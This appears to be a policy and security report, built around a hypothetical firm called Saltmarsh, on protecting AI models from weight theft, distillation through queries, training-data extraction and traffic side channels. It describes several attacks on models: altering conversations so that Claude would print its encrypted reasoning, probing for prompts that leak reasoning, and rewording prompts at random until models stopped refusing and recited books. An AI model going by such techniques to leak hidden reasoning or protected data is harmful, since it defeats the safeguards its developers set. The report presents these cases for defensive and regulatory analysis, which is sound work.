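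Outsiders have also broken into leading AI companies. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. In one such attack, which Microsoft disclosed in January 2024, Russian state hackers guessed the password of an old test account that had no multi-factor authentication. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of the company's technology, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Suppliers are also vulnerable, as the October 2026 breaches at the hosting firm Fireworks showed.

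### What the lack of public cases can show

OpenAI told its employees about the 2023 break-in but not the public, who learned of it more than a year later. Outsiders may learn little even when a company announces an incident. After OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, the FBI declined to comment and others called for more transparency, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026). A developer may also fail to recognise an attack by a foreign state, because it lacks the classified intelligence that governments have.

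If each theft has a one in ten chance of becoming public, independently of the others, the lack of public cases is good evidence against dozens of thefts but weak evidence against a handful. The chance that none of k thefts becomes public is 0.9ᵏ, which is 59% for five thefts and 4% for thirty. If only one theft in a hundred becomes public, even thirty would probably all stay hidden.

The chance that a theft will be discovered also depends on who commits it. A criminal who steals weights to sell them or demand a ransom has to tell someone, while an intelligence service can use them secretly for years. The lack of reported thefts is therefore better evidence that criminals have not stolen weights than that states have not.

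It also doesn't show that the developers' controls worked. Some thieves may not have tried to steal weights, because they had easier options. Copying a model's abilities through queries, as American agencies say six Chinese companies did, doesn't require a break-in. If developers make such copying harder, stealing the weights may become more attractive.

### Whether tight access slows research

Researchers object that these controls take up their time. If 300 people at Saltmarsh each lose 20 minutes a day to logins and approvals, the company loses 100 hours of work a day, about as much as 12 full-time employees do. Delays also discourage small, speculative experiments, an effect that is harder to measure.

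Rate limits are a particular problem for researchers who study how a model works internally. Suppose the assistant has 100 layers and each produces 16,000 two-byte numbers for every token. Recording them all takes 3.2 megabytes per token, so at a limit of 1 megabyte per second, a researcher would wait 53 minutes for the data on a text of 1,000 tokens. Many of these researchers work on safety, so the controls could slow down some of the work that makes a model less dangerous if its weights are stolen.

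Although the Code restricts access to models, Appendix 3.4 also requires signatories to give evaluation teams adequate access, including, as appropriate, to internal calculations and to the version of the model with the fewest safety mitigations. A thief would probably want that version most. The Code directs signatories to consider this risk and secure the evaluations accordingly, but does not specify how.

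The usual reply is that most researchers need to use the weights but don't need a copy of them. The researcher who waited 53 minutes could instead run her analysis program on the cluster, where it would read the 3.2 gigabytes, and download only a chart of a few hundred kilobytes. Saltmarsh could also approve routine jobs automatically and let staff experiment freely on smaller models that aren't worth stealing.

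This works less well for new kinds of research, because somebody has to build and review new tools first. If the security team takes three weeks to review each tool, researchers may start to share accounts or keep private checkpoints, which would leave the weights less secure than before. The drawbacks of tight access therefore depend heavily on how many engineers the company assigns to the tools, and on whether it builds them before researchers get used to copying the files.

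## Restrictions on API access and copying through queries

Someone without access to Saltmarsh's model weights can still open an account, send questions and keep the answers. The company's internal access controls do not prevent this, because the API exists to send answers to outsiders. Saltmarsh can only control who can ask questions, how many they can ask, and how much each answer reveals.

### Controls at the public interface

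Every request to the API carries a key, which identifies the account but not the person using it. An identity check, such as a passport scan or a company registration number, links the account to a person or firm. Strict checks put off honest customers, so a company may ask for little at sign-up and more later. In its September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) says it can require identification when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and that it bans accounts that fail the check.

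A rate limit caps how many requests or tokens an account may send in a minute or a day. In a staged release, the developer offers a new model to a few vetted users first and widens access later. Logs record who asked what, which lets security staff look for accounts that act together.

A developer can also withhold the probabilities that the model calculates for every token in its vocabulary before it outputs one. Some APIs return the most likely tokens with their probabilities, which help customers judge how certain an answer is but also help anyone trying to copy the model. A model in training learns more from "pneumonia 60%, bronchitis 35%" than from the word "pneumonia" alone.

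### What the European standard and the Code ask for

Provision 5.2.2-2 of ETSI's EN 304 223 requires developers that offer an API to outside customers or collaborators to "apply controls that mitigate attacks on the AI system via the API". One example it gives is limiting the access rate, which slows attackers and so makes it harder for them to reverse engineer or poison a model. Developers could choose other controls, and the standard does not specify how low a rate limit should be.

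The provisions on logs and outputs are weaker. The standard requires system operators to log what users do, but only recommends analysing the logs. It also recommends, but does not require, that developers check whether a model's outputs let users reverse engineer its non-public aspects. Saltmarsh could therefore conform without anyone reading its logs, although it would have to read them to find coordinated accounts.

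Measure 5.1 of the EU's Code of Practice lists staged access as an example of a safety mitigation. A signatory might limit API access to vetted users and expand it as it learns from monitoring how people use the model. A signatory that keeps the risks acceptable by other means can open its model to everyone at launch. Measure 5.1 belongs to the Code's commitment on safety, which mainly concerns dangerous behaviour and misuse, rather than to Commitment 6 on security.

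### Extraction: recovering parts of a model

Extraction recovers facts about the original model, sometimes including its weights, whereas distillation trains a new model to behave like it.

The best-known extraction study is *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. It concerned the last layer of a language model, which turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

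z = W·g

Here g is the list of h internal numbers, W is the layer's matrix of weights, and z is the list of scores. If Saltmarsh's assistant has 16,000 internal numbers and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, those 16,000 numbers determine all 100,000 scores in each list. Lists from many prompts therefore share a mathematical structure that can reveal h and, apart from an unknown transformation, W.

The team spent under $20 on queries to recover this layer from two small OpenAI models, and confirmed that h was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. They also found h for the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost less than $2,000. They told the affected companies before publishing. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs, and OpenAI stopped customers from combining the features that had exposed the scores.

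The last layer of Saltmarsh's assistant would hold 1.6 billion of its 500 billion weights, or about 0.3%. Nobody could run the model with those weights alone, but its dimensions may be a trade secret.

Matthew Finlayson and colleagues independently found the same weakness in 2024 and estimated h for GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 4,096. They also noted that customers can use the structure in the scores to detect when a provider has replaced a model without telling them. Also in 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues showed how to recover all the weights of a small image classifier with just over a million parameters. The hardest step took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer. Their method needs very precise numerical outputs, whereas a chatbot returns text. No one is publicly known to have recovered a whole large language model through its API.

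By 2026, attackers were more interested in hidden reasoning traces than in weights. Anthropic describes one company that sent over twelve thousand test requests to find out which would make Anthropic's model, Claude, reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the few that worked in a larger campaign to extract the non-public traces and distil the model.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

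In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and its answer. The September report added campaigns by seven companies.

| Company | Period or disclosure | Exchanges | Accounts, where Anthropic gave a number |
|---|---|---|---|
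| DeepSeek | Disclosed in February | Over 150,000 | |
| Moonshot AI | Disclosed in February | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| MiniMax | Disclosed in February | Over 13 million | |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
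| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | |

The September report also covers SenseTime, which bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude. The report accuses MiniMax of running a resale service through a shell company to collect more such transcripts.

A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, as thousands of honest customers might, so single requests revealed little. But Anthropic noticed variations of such prompts arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and synchronized their requests. Anthropic linked the accounts to particular companies through network addresses, request metadata, and reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. It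 detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

These numbers all come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies and campaigns for tighter controls on selling chips to China. They overstate the amount of training data. Alibaba used Claude partly to build its own software, and Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as its own, saving at least some for training. But the numbers could also be too low, because they leave out any campaign that Anthropic did not detect.

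The US government supports the general accusation. A joint advisory that NSA, CISA and the FBI issued in September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, names five of the same companies, adds StepFun, and calls distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. Some of its details are doubtful. For example, it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out.

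### Why limits on each account fail

If a distiller has m accounts and each may send L requests a day, collecting N answers takes this many days:

d = N / (m·L)

Saltmarsh can limit the number of requests each account makes per day, but someone distilling its model can get around the limit by using more accounts. With a limit of 1,000 requests a day per account, one account would need five and a half years to collect two million answers, while 500 accounts would need four days.

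Each account in such a group can look ordinary. In the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February, accounts averaged about 670 total exchanges each. Xiaomi's accounts averaged about 13 a day. Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day was about 860 per account, which a programmer with a busy coding agent might also reach. To cut that peak by 99% with a per-account limit, Anthropic would have had to allow each account fewer than nine requests a day. Saltmarsh could not set such a low limit either, because an insurer's claims software sends thousands of requests an hour.

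Banning accounts one at a time has a similar weakness. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba switched to another. Distillers often use resale services, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

A limit works better when it covers a group of linked accounts, so the developer's main task is to find which accounts are linked. A single developer may see only part of a campaign that uses several cloud platforms and companies' models. NSA, CISA and FBI therefore recommend that model developers, cloud platforms and resellers compare what they see. They also suggest watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. Neither measure would stop SenseTime from buying transcripts, because the people who created them may have been ordinary users with modest usage.

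### Encryption and hidden reasoning

Encryption does not prevent most of this copying. TLS protects an answer from eavesdroppers on its way to the customer, but here the customer is the one copying it. Encrypting the stored weights does not help either, because someone distilling the model never accesses them.

Reasoning traces are a partial exception. The model may need its earlier reasoning to continue a conversation, but the customer doesn't need to read it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, explains that Claude's API gives customers the reasoning in encrypted form, and their software sends it back with the next request. Some users got around the encryption without breaking it. They altered the earlier conversation so that Claude, which could read the reasoning, would print it.

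Anthropic's API now checks that the conversation before a block of reasoning has not changed. The check covers every account on the newest models, and accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on several slightly older ones. On some models, only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked account, can reuse it.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives an early estimate that the company's new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the figure refers to reasoning tokens. The estimate can only include distillers that Anthropic knows about.

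Distillers can still collect final answers and summaries of the reasoning. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, describes a test in which Anthropic trained models on Claude's outputs. A model trained on full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning lowered the copy's score by 8.6 points. How much the summaries helped depends on the model's score before training.

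Distillers may also move to a model with weaker protection. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, then Anthropic's best publicly available model, because its safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model.

The effect on Chinese developers is hard to measure. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) says the new blocks at OpenAI and Anthropic are partly responsible for delays to models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5. But new American limits on the use of overseas data centres took effect in the same month and could explain much of the delay. Nine days earlier, Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) described China's use of distillation as broadening.

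### Restricted models and unauthorised access

Staged release limits access to customers the developer has chosen, which keeps attackers from opening many accounts. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public, while seven companies were copying models that anyone could sign up for. This is only modest evidence that staged release works, because an attacker who used a vetted customer's account carefully might have escaped notice.

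Vetted access can also fail if unauthorised users get in through a contractor. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's systems. Even if Saltmarsh chose forty trustworthy hospitals, unauthorised users could still get in through a contractor that tests the model for it.

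Restrictions by country have been much less effective. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but resellers got around this with false identities, stolen payment cards and API keys stolen from legitimate customers. A stolen key defeats an identity check because the customer has already passed it. Unlike the people who obtained the weights of Meta's LLaMA in 2023, an unauthorised API user does not have the model's weights, so the developer can end the access once it notices.

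### Replies from China and action in Washington

Most of the public response to the accusations has come from the Chinese government rather than the companies. In April, the White House accused organisations based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation in a memo, and the Chinese embassy called this "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. After the September advisory, China's Ministry of Commerce called the charges groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The ministry argued that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

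The ministry is right about distillation, which Anthropic itself calls a legitimate training method, but this does not address the more specific allegations of fake accounts and stolen cards.

The American response has so far consisted mainly of information and advice. According to the security association ASIS, the government promised in its April memo to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, and explore ways to hold foreign organisations accountable. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the government had not responded to the allegations by putting any of the accused companies on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations it names. In November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft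 Act.

### Is distillation model theft?

The title of that bill treats distillation as theft. If the word has the same meaning in recital 115 of the AI Act and in Commitment 6 of the Code, European developers already have to protect their models against distillation. The argument has three premises:

1. Someone can steal a model without copying its weights.
2. A distiller takes the model's abilities without the developer's permission.
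3. The harm is similar to the harm from stolen weights.

The first premise is the weakest as a reading of the Code. A distilled model has different weights, and the original's weights remain secret. The Code's duty lasts until the parameters are public or securely deleted, and the protections in Appendix 4 cover the parameters, the systems that hold them and the people who can access them. None of these measures deals with customers who buy a model's outputs, so if "theft" included distillation, the Code would impose a duty without listing any measure that helps to meet it.

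Recital 115 supports the broader reading more strongly, because it refers to protecting the model and its algorithms as well as its weights. A company that loses its lead to a copy may not care how the rival made it, but legislators can name distillation when they want to cover it. Zhou describes a clause in the Senate's draft defence bill that would bar the Defense Department from using certain Chinese models and other models derived from them, expressly including those derived through distillation.

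The second premise depends on how the distiller got the answers. Permission to use an API covers the account and the purpose as well as the question, and Anthropic's terms prohibit using Claude to build competing models. A company that opens thousands of accounts under false names doesn't have permission, even if the developer would answer each of its questions for an honest customer. Similarly, American trade secret law lets a rival reverse engineer a product that it obtained lawfully, but treats misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a secret.

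The premise is harder to defend when a genuine customer trains a small model on answers it paid for, or when a company buys transcripts from someone else. The customer may be breaking a contract, but the buyer may not be if it never accepted the terms. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that some prominent early research on reasoning models built on Google's Gemini.

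On the third premise, the harms of distillation and weight theft overlap but differ in degree. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. In a later report, it adds that a distilled model can help someone gain dangerous biological or hacking capabilities even if the copied exchanges contained little on those subjects. Someone who steals weights gets all of the model's abilities at once, while a distiller needs a capable model of its own, many chips and time, and gets an imperfect copy.

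Estimates of how imperfect distilled copies are vary, even within the US government. White House adviser Michael Kratsios doubted the value of such models, while the September advisory says distillation greatly shortens development times. Interconnects treats the size of the benefit as the central question. The number of exchanges alone does not show how large the benefit is. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, they would total 151 billion tokens, or 1.5% of the ten trillion that Saltmarsh used to train its assistant. But a small amount of well-chosen data late in training can change a model a great deal.

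The argument therefore fails for distillation in general, mainly because of the first premise. That failure matters less for the 2026 campaigns, because both texts also mention unauthorised access. A company that gets into an API with a stolen key has plainly gained unauthorised access, whatever the copying is called. The AI Office could reasonably expect Saltmarsh to detect fake and stolen accounts as part of adequate cybersecurity, but it would have a much weaker case if the company had only failed to stop a paying customer who had broken Saltmarsh's terms.

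EN 304 223 requires controls against "attacks on the AI system", which raises a similar question about whether copying through queries counts as an attack. The standard's example includes the words "reverse engineer", which fit extraction. But distillation through paid accounts leaves the system working normally, so a developer could argue that it is a breach of contract rather than an attack.

### The cost to honest users

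Anthropic's filter for attempts to extract reasoning wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of honest requests, according to 许. Even a rate that low can block many honest requests, because APIs handle so many. Suppose a developer gets ten million requests a day, 1% of them from distillers, and its filter catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of honest requests. It would block 90,000 distillers' requests and 9,900 honest ones. If distillers cut back to 5,000 requests a day, the filter would catch 4,500 of them and still block about 10,000 honest ones. More than two thirds of the blocked requests would then come from honest customers, so the developer would need to adjust the filter as distillers' requests fell.

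Blocked requests can also cost honest customers money. To make repeated attempts expensive, Anthropic has charged for blocked requests since September where the filter's error rate is below 0.1%. The check on altered conversations may also force developers to rewrite legitimate software, which often shortens a long conversation to save money or changes the model's tools halfway through. They can have the API drop the old reasoning instead, but Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase the number of tokens they pay for. Anthropic also loses income from distillers, who are paying customers, and has turned away trillions of tokens of their traffic.

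NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, to make the copied data less useful. Customers would find this harder to notice than an error message. If Saltmarsh wrongly suspected an insurer and altered its responses, the insurer might receive slightly worse claims assessments for months, and neither it nor the policyholders whose claims it rejected would know why.

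When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent requests that looked like distillation to a weaker model and told the user, as *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* describes. A separate safeguard against using the model for frontier AI development was invisible to users. Willison (2026) quotes the company's estimate that this safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After a backlash over the hidden safeguard, a spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". Telling users about the switch to a weaker model gives a distiller some warning, but it also lets an honest customer complain or take the work elsewhere.

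### The cost to outside researchers

Researchers who test models can look a lot like distillers. They send thousands of similar prompts, sometimes from several accounts, and often want to see the model's reasoning. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the threat of account suspensions and lawsuits was discouraging independent safety research. They proposed that developers promise not to punish good-faith research.

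Measure 3.5 of the Code of Practice adopts part of this idea. Signatories give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the reasoning traces, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. They also promise not to retaliate legally or technically against evaluators who follow certain rules. These commitments help researchers whom a developer has accepted, but a doctoral student with an ordinary account still faces the same filters as other users.

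Customers without token probabilities cannot use Finlayson's method to detect a replaced model. Special access cannot fully solve this problem, because the method is most useful to customers who don't trust the provider's own account. Saltmarsh could return rounded probabilities for a few likely tokens, which would still help customers judge the model's confidence. Heavier rounding makes extraction harder, but it may leave too little detail to detect a replacement.

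## Leaks of training data and user data

Some older rules on personal data require encryption, which Article 55 of the AI Act and the American state acts do not mention. These rules matter to Saltmarsh because its claim files and the prompts insurers send it contain names, diagnoses and bank details. Regulators wrote most of these rules with databases and laptops in mind, so they deal with some AI leaks much better than others.

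### Duties to encrypt personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable person. Article 32, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Security of processing*, requires security measures that suit the risk, including, "as appropriate", encryption and pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). A company may take into account the cost, the state of the art and the harm a leak could do. British law has the same wording, and *Encryption and data protection*, from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), notes that the law does not define "appropriate".

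This duty is conditional, but Saltmarsh would struggle to defend leaving diagnoses unencrypted when encryption is cheap and routine. A breach of Article 32 can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duty also applies directly to firms that process data for others, such as the company that hosts Saltmarsh's servers.

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, covers hospitals, health insurers and contractors that handle patient records for them. Saltmarsh becomes such a contractor when an American health insurer sends it claims. Encryption is currently an "addressable" requirement, which means a company can leave records unencrypted if it documents why encrypting them would not be reasonable and appropriate, and adopts an equivalent safeguard where that is reasonable.

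The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has proposed to end that choice. Its *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) would require encryption of all electronic patient records at rest and in transit, with exceptions for old equipment that the company plans to replace, patients who ask for an unencrypted copy, emergencies and certain medical devices. HHS argues that cost may have been a good reason not to encrypt in 2003 but rarely is today.

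The proposal may not become law for years, if ever. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that HHS has moved the planned date of the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and now lists it as a long-term action. The firm suspects that HHS will adopt only some of the proposals, probably the less controversial ones.

The existing rules give companies another reason to encrypt. Companies must report breaches of "unsecured" patient information, and stored records encrypted in line with NIST's guidance do not count as unsecured. If a burglar steals an encrypted backup of Saltmarsh's training set without the key, Saltmarsh need not notify anyone under this rule. The exemption does not apply if a criminal logs in as an engineer and reads the same files.

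The New York Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, used to let companies base their encryption measures on a risk assessment. Its *2023 DFS Cybersecurity Regulation* (2023) instead requires companies to have a written policy mandating encryption of non-public information at rest and in transit over external networks. The change took effect on 1 November 2024, according to Debevoise's *A Summary of the Final Amendments to the NYDFS Cyber Rules* (2023).

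The FTC's Safeguards Rule is similar and covers lenders, tax preparers and other financial companies that are not banks. It also limits each authorised user to the customer information they need for their work (eCFR, *§ 314.4 Elements*).

| Rule | Must a company encrypt? | When it may do something else |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 32 | As appropriate to the risk | When its own assessment supports that, though a regulator can disagree |
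| HIPAA Security Rule, current | Yes, unless encryption is not reasonable and appropriate | When it documents its reasons |
| HIPAA Security Rule, proposed | Yes, at rest and in transit | In the listed exceptions, with other safeguards |
| New York financial regulation | Yes, at rest and in transit over external networks | At rest only, if encryption is infeasible and the security chief approves an alternative in writing |
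| FTC Safeguards Rule | Yes, at rest and in transit over external networks | In either case, if encryption is infeasible and the official in charge approves an alternative |

New York exempts some small companies from its encryption requirement, including those with fewer than 20 employees and contractors. A start-up with 15 people could hold thousands of sensitive records that this regulation doesn't require it to encrypt.

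### Training sets, prompts and logs

HHS states that HIPAA protects patient information in training data, prediction models and algorithm data when a regulated organisation keeps it for its covered functions, which include treatment and payment. In a footnote, HHS adds that keeping records for research is not a covered function, so a university hospital that trains an experimental model may be treated differently. HIPAA does not cover data from which a company has properly removed patients' identities.

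The New York regulation does not cover Saltmarsh directly, because Saltmarsh is neither a bank nor an insurer. But the insurers it supplies must have policies on their suppliers' security, with guidelines on encryption and multi-factor authentication where relevant. The FTC's rule requires companies to have contracts that oblige their service providers to maintain suitable safeguards. An insurer's lawyer is therefore likely to ask Saltmarsh to encrypt stored prompts and logs as well as the claim files.

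In October 2024, New York's financial regulator issued a letter on AI risks. National Law Review's *NYDFS Issues Industry Letter on Risks Arising from Artificial Intelligence* describes it as guidance on applying the existing regulation. The risks listed in the letter include the theft of large amounts of non-public information and weaknesses at suppliers.

Both financial rules require encryption in transit over external networks but not internal ones. Saltmarsh could therefore encrypt a prompt on its way from an insurer, then send it unencrypted between its own machines. The rules have no specific provisions on data in use, so they do not require confidential computing.

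Deleting data can protect it where encryption cannot. The FTC's rule requires companies to dispose of customer information within two years of last using it to serve that customer, unless they have a legitimate business reason to keep it. A developer might claim future training as such a reason, and if regulators accepted that, the exception could cover almost any log.

### Guidance that names algorithms

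In May 2025 the NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued *AI Data Security*. *AI Data Security* recommends AES-256 encryption, which it calls the de facto industry standard. For data in transit, it recommends TLS with AES-256 or post-quantum encryption. It also advises companies to use storage devices that comply with FIPS 140-3, an American government standard for the components that carry out encryption.

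The guidance goes beyond the financial rules by recommending that companies protect data during processing, using secure enclaves (trusted execution environments). It also advises them to give a model's output the same classification as its input. At Saltmarsh, a summary of a confidential claim would then be as restricted as the claim. User feedback that goes back into a model would need the same protection as the original training data.

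This guidance is voluntary. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA only encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. The guidance covers three risks at length: unreliable data suppliers, deliberately poisoned data and data drift (a gradual change in the data a system receives). These mainly threaten the accuracy of data rather than its secrecy.

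### Data clauses in the European standard

ETSI's EN 304 223 requires developers, system operators, data custodians and end-users to protect sensitive data, such as training data, from unauthorised access. It refers them to clause 5.2.3 for details on securing data, but that clause covers supply chains and does not explain how to store data safely. As with weights, developers must put "proportionate protections" in place for training data that could be confidential.

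Another provision limits training data that is not based on public sources to the training and development environments, which must be separate and restricted. Saltmarsh could not copy real claim files to its customer-facing servers or use them in a sales demonstration. This makes sense because outsiders could get at the files more easily there than in a closed training cluster.

However, a trained model leaves the development environment, and it may have memorised some of the files. The standard only recommends checking model outputs, including for training data, so Saltmarsh could keep its files strictly separate and never test what the model reveals. But the standard requires data custodians to ensure that a system's intended use suits the sensitivity of its training data. Without an output test, a custodian would find it hard to approve a public chatbot trained on medical claims.

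### A model that recites its training data

Saltmarsh's claims model could leak a real claimant's diagnosis in a sample letter because it had memorised the claim file. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines memorisation as the encoding of specific training passages in a model's weights, so that the model gives them a very high probability. Extraction means getting the model to output such a passage. Researchers commonly test for it by giving the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token training passage and checking whether it continues with the other 50.

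*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) measures the probability that a model will produce exactly the right continuation:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability that the model gives to the first correct token, p₂ to the second, and so on. If every correct token has a probability of 99%, P is about 60%. At 90% per token, P is only 0.5%, but someone who tried 200 times would have a better than even chance of getting the passage. At 30% per token, the model would effectively never produce it.

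The largest models in that study had not memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B, a downloadable model from Meta, had memorised a few almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel.

Companies that sell access to a model usually add filters and train the model to refuse such requests. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested these safeguards on four commercial models. The researchers gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more. When a model refused at the start, they made random changes to the prompt until the model complied.

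| Model | Share of the first Harry Potter novel recovered near-verbatim | Did the researchers have to get around a refusal first? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes, and it later refused to continue |

They also extracted George Orwell's *1984* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These results are unusual. In most experiments, the model reproduced at least part of the first chapter but then often departed from the real text. The researchers used different settings for each model and warn against using the results to rank the models. The companies have since released newer models.

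A model's memorisation of Harry Potter is also weak evidence that it would memorise a claim file, because models memorise repeated text much more readily, and copies and quotations of Harry Potter are all over the internet. Each of Saltmarsh's files may appear only once in the training data, but some risk remains. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including some that appeared in just one training document.

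A model can give a matching answer without having memorised it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes a test in which capable models reproduced training text and similar text from outside the training set at essentially the same rate, because they were copying from the prompt. It proposes comparing the two kinds of text and counting a passage as extracted only if its probability is higher than ordinary predictability would explain. Saltmarsh could hold back a few thousand claim files from training for this comparison, to reduce the risk of mistaking a standard sentence such as "we regret to inform you" for a leak.

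Neither encryption nor access control would have stopped the leak of the claimant's diagnosis, because the weights must be decrypted for the model to run and the customer was entitled to ask it questions. Limiting the model to fewer customers would only have reduced the number of people who might see the diagnosis.

The more useful safeguards change what the model learns or what it can output. Before training, Saltmarsh could delete duplicate files and replace names and diagnoses with realistic invented ones. It could also block answers that match a real file, though a filter for exact matches would miss a paraphrase that still named a claimant.

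NSA also suggests differential privacy, which adds carefully measured noise so that no single record has much effect on the result. For a training method M and two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, it guarantees that:

Pr[M(D) gives S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) gives S] + δ

S is any possible set of results, ε is the privacy budget, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. With ε = 2, including a record in the training data can make a result at most about 7.4 times more likely, apart from that allowance. If a model that had never seen a claimant's account number had a one in a billion chance of producing it, training on the claimant's record could raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in a billion, plus δ.

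Differential privacy makes models less capable. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained with differential privacy (ε = 2). Google detected no memorisation in its tests but found the model about as capable as ordinary models from five years earlier. The privacy guarantee covered each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than each person, so it would be weaker for someone whose details appeared in many sequences.

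### When the model itself contains personal data

If a model can output a person's diagnosis from its training data, its weights may count as personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that regulators cannot treat every model trained on personal data as anonymous and must decide case by case.

For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of someone extracting the personal data of people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of someone obtaining such data through queries, whether deliberately or by accident. Regulators consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, and they expect the developer to have documents that support its claim of anonymity.

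In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority had argued instead that large language models do not store personal data, because they hold only fragments of text and the relationships between them. The extraction studies make that position hard to defend for long passages that a model can reproduce. But they do not show that a model contains personal data about everyone in its training set.

The Board's opinion, which guides regulators but does not bind courts, could give Saltmarsh a duty to protect its weights even where the AI Act does not. Saltmarsh's claims model is probably outside Article 55 of that Act, but if the model has memorised real claimants' details, Article 32 of the GDPR applies to the weights as well as the claim files. Saltmarsh would then have to protect every copy of the weights at a level suited to medical records, and publishing the weights could disclose those records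 to everyone.

### Guessing a topic from encrypted traffic

Someone who watches Saltmarsh's network traffic can learn about a conversation without decrypting it. TLS hides the content of each message but not its approximate size or timing. Because chat services send answers in small pieces, the encrypted traffic reveals a pattern of sizes and pauses. An internet provider, a government or someone on the same wireless network could record that pattern.

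In 2024 researchers at Ben-Gurion University used the sizes of an AI assistant's encrypted messages to work out the length of each token, then used a language model to guess the words. They accurately reconstructed 29% of the assistant's answers and inferred the topic of 55%. Some providers responded by padding their messages or sending several tokens together.

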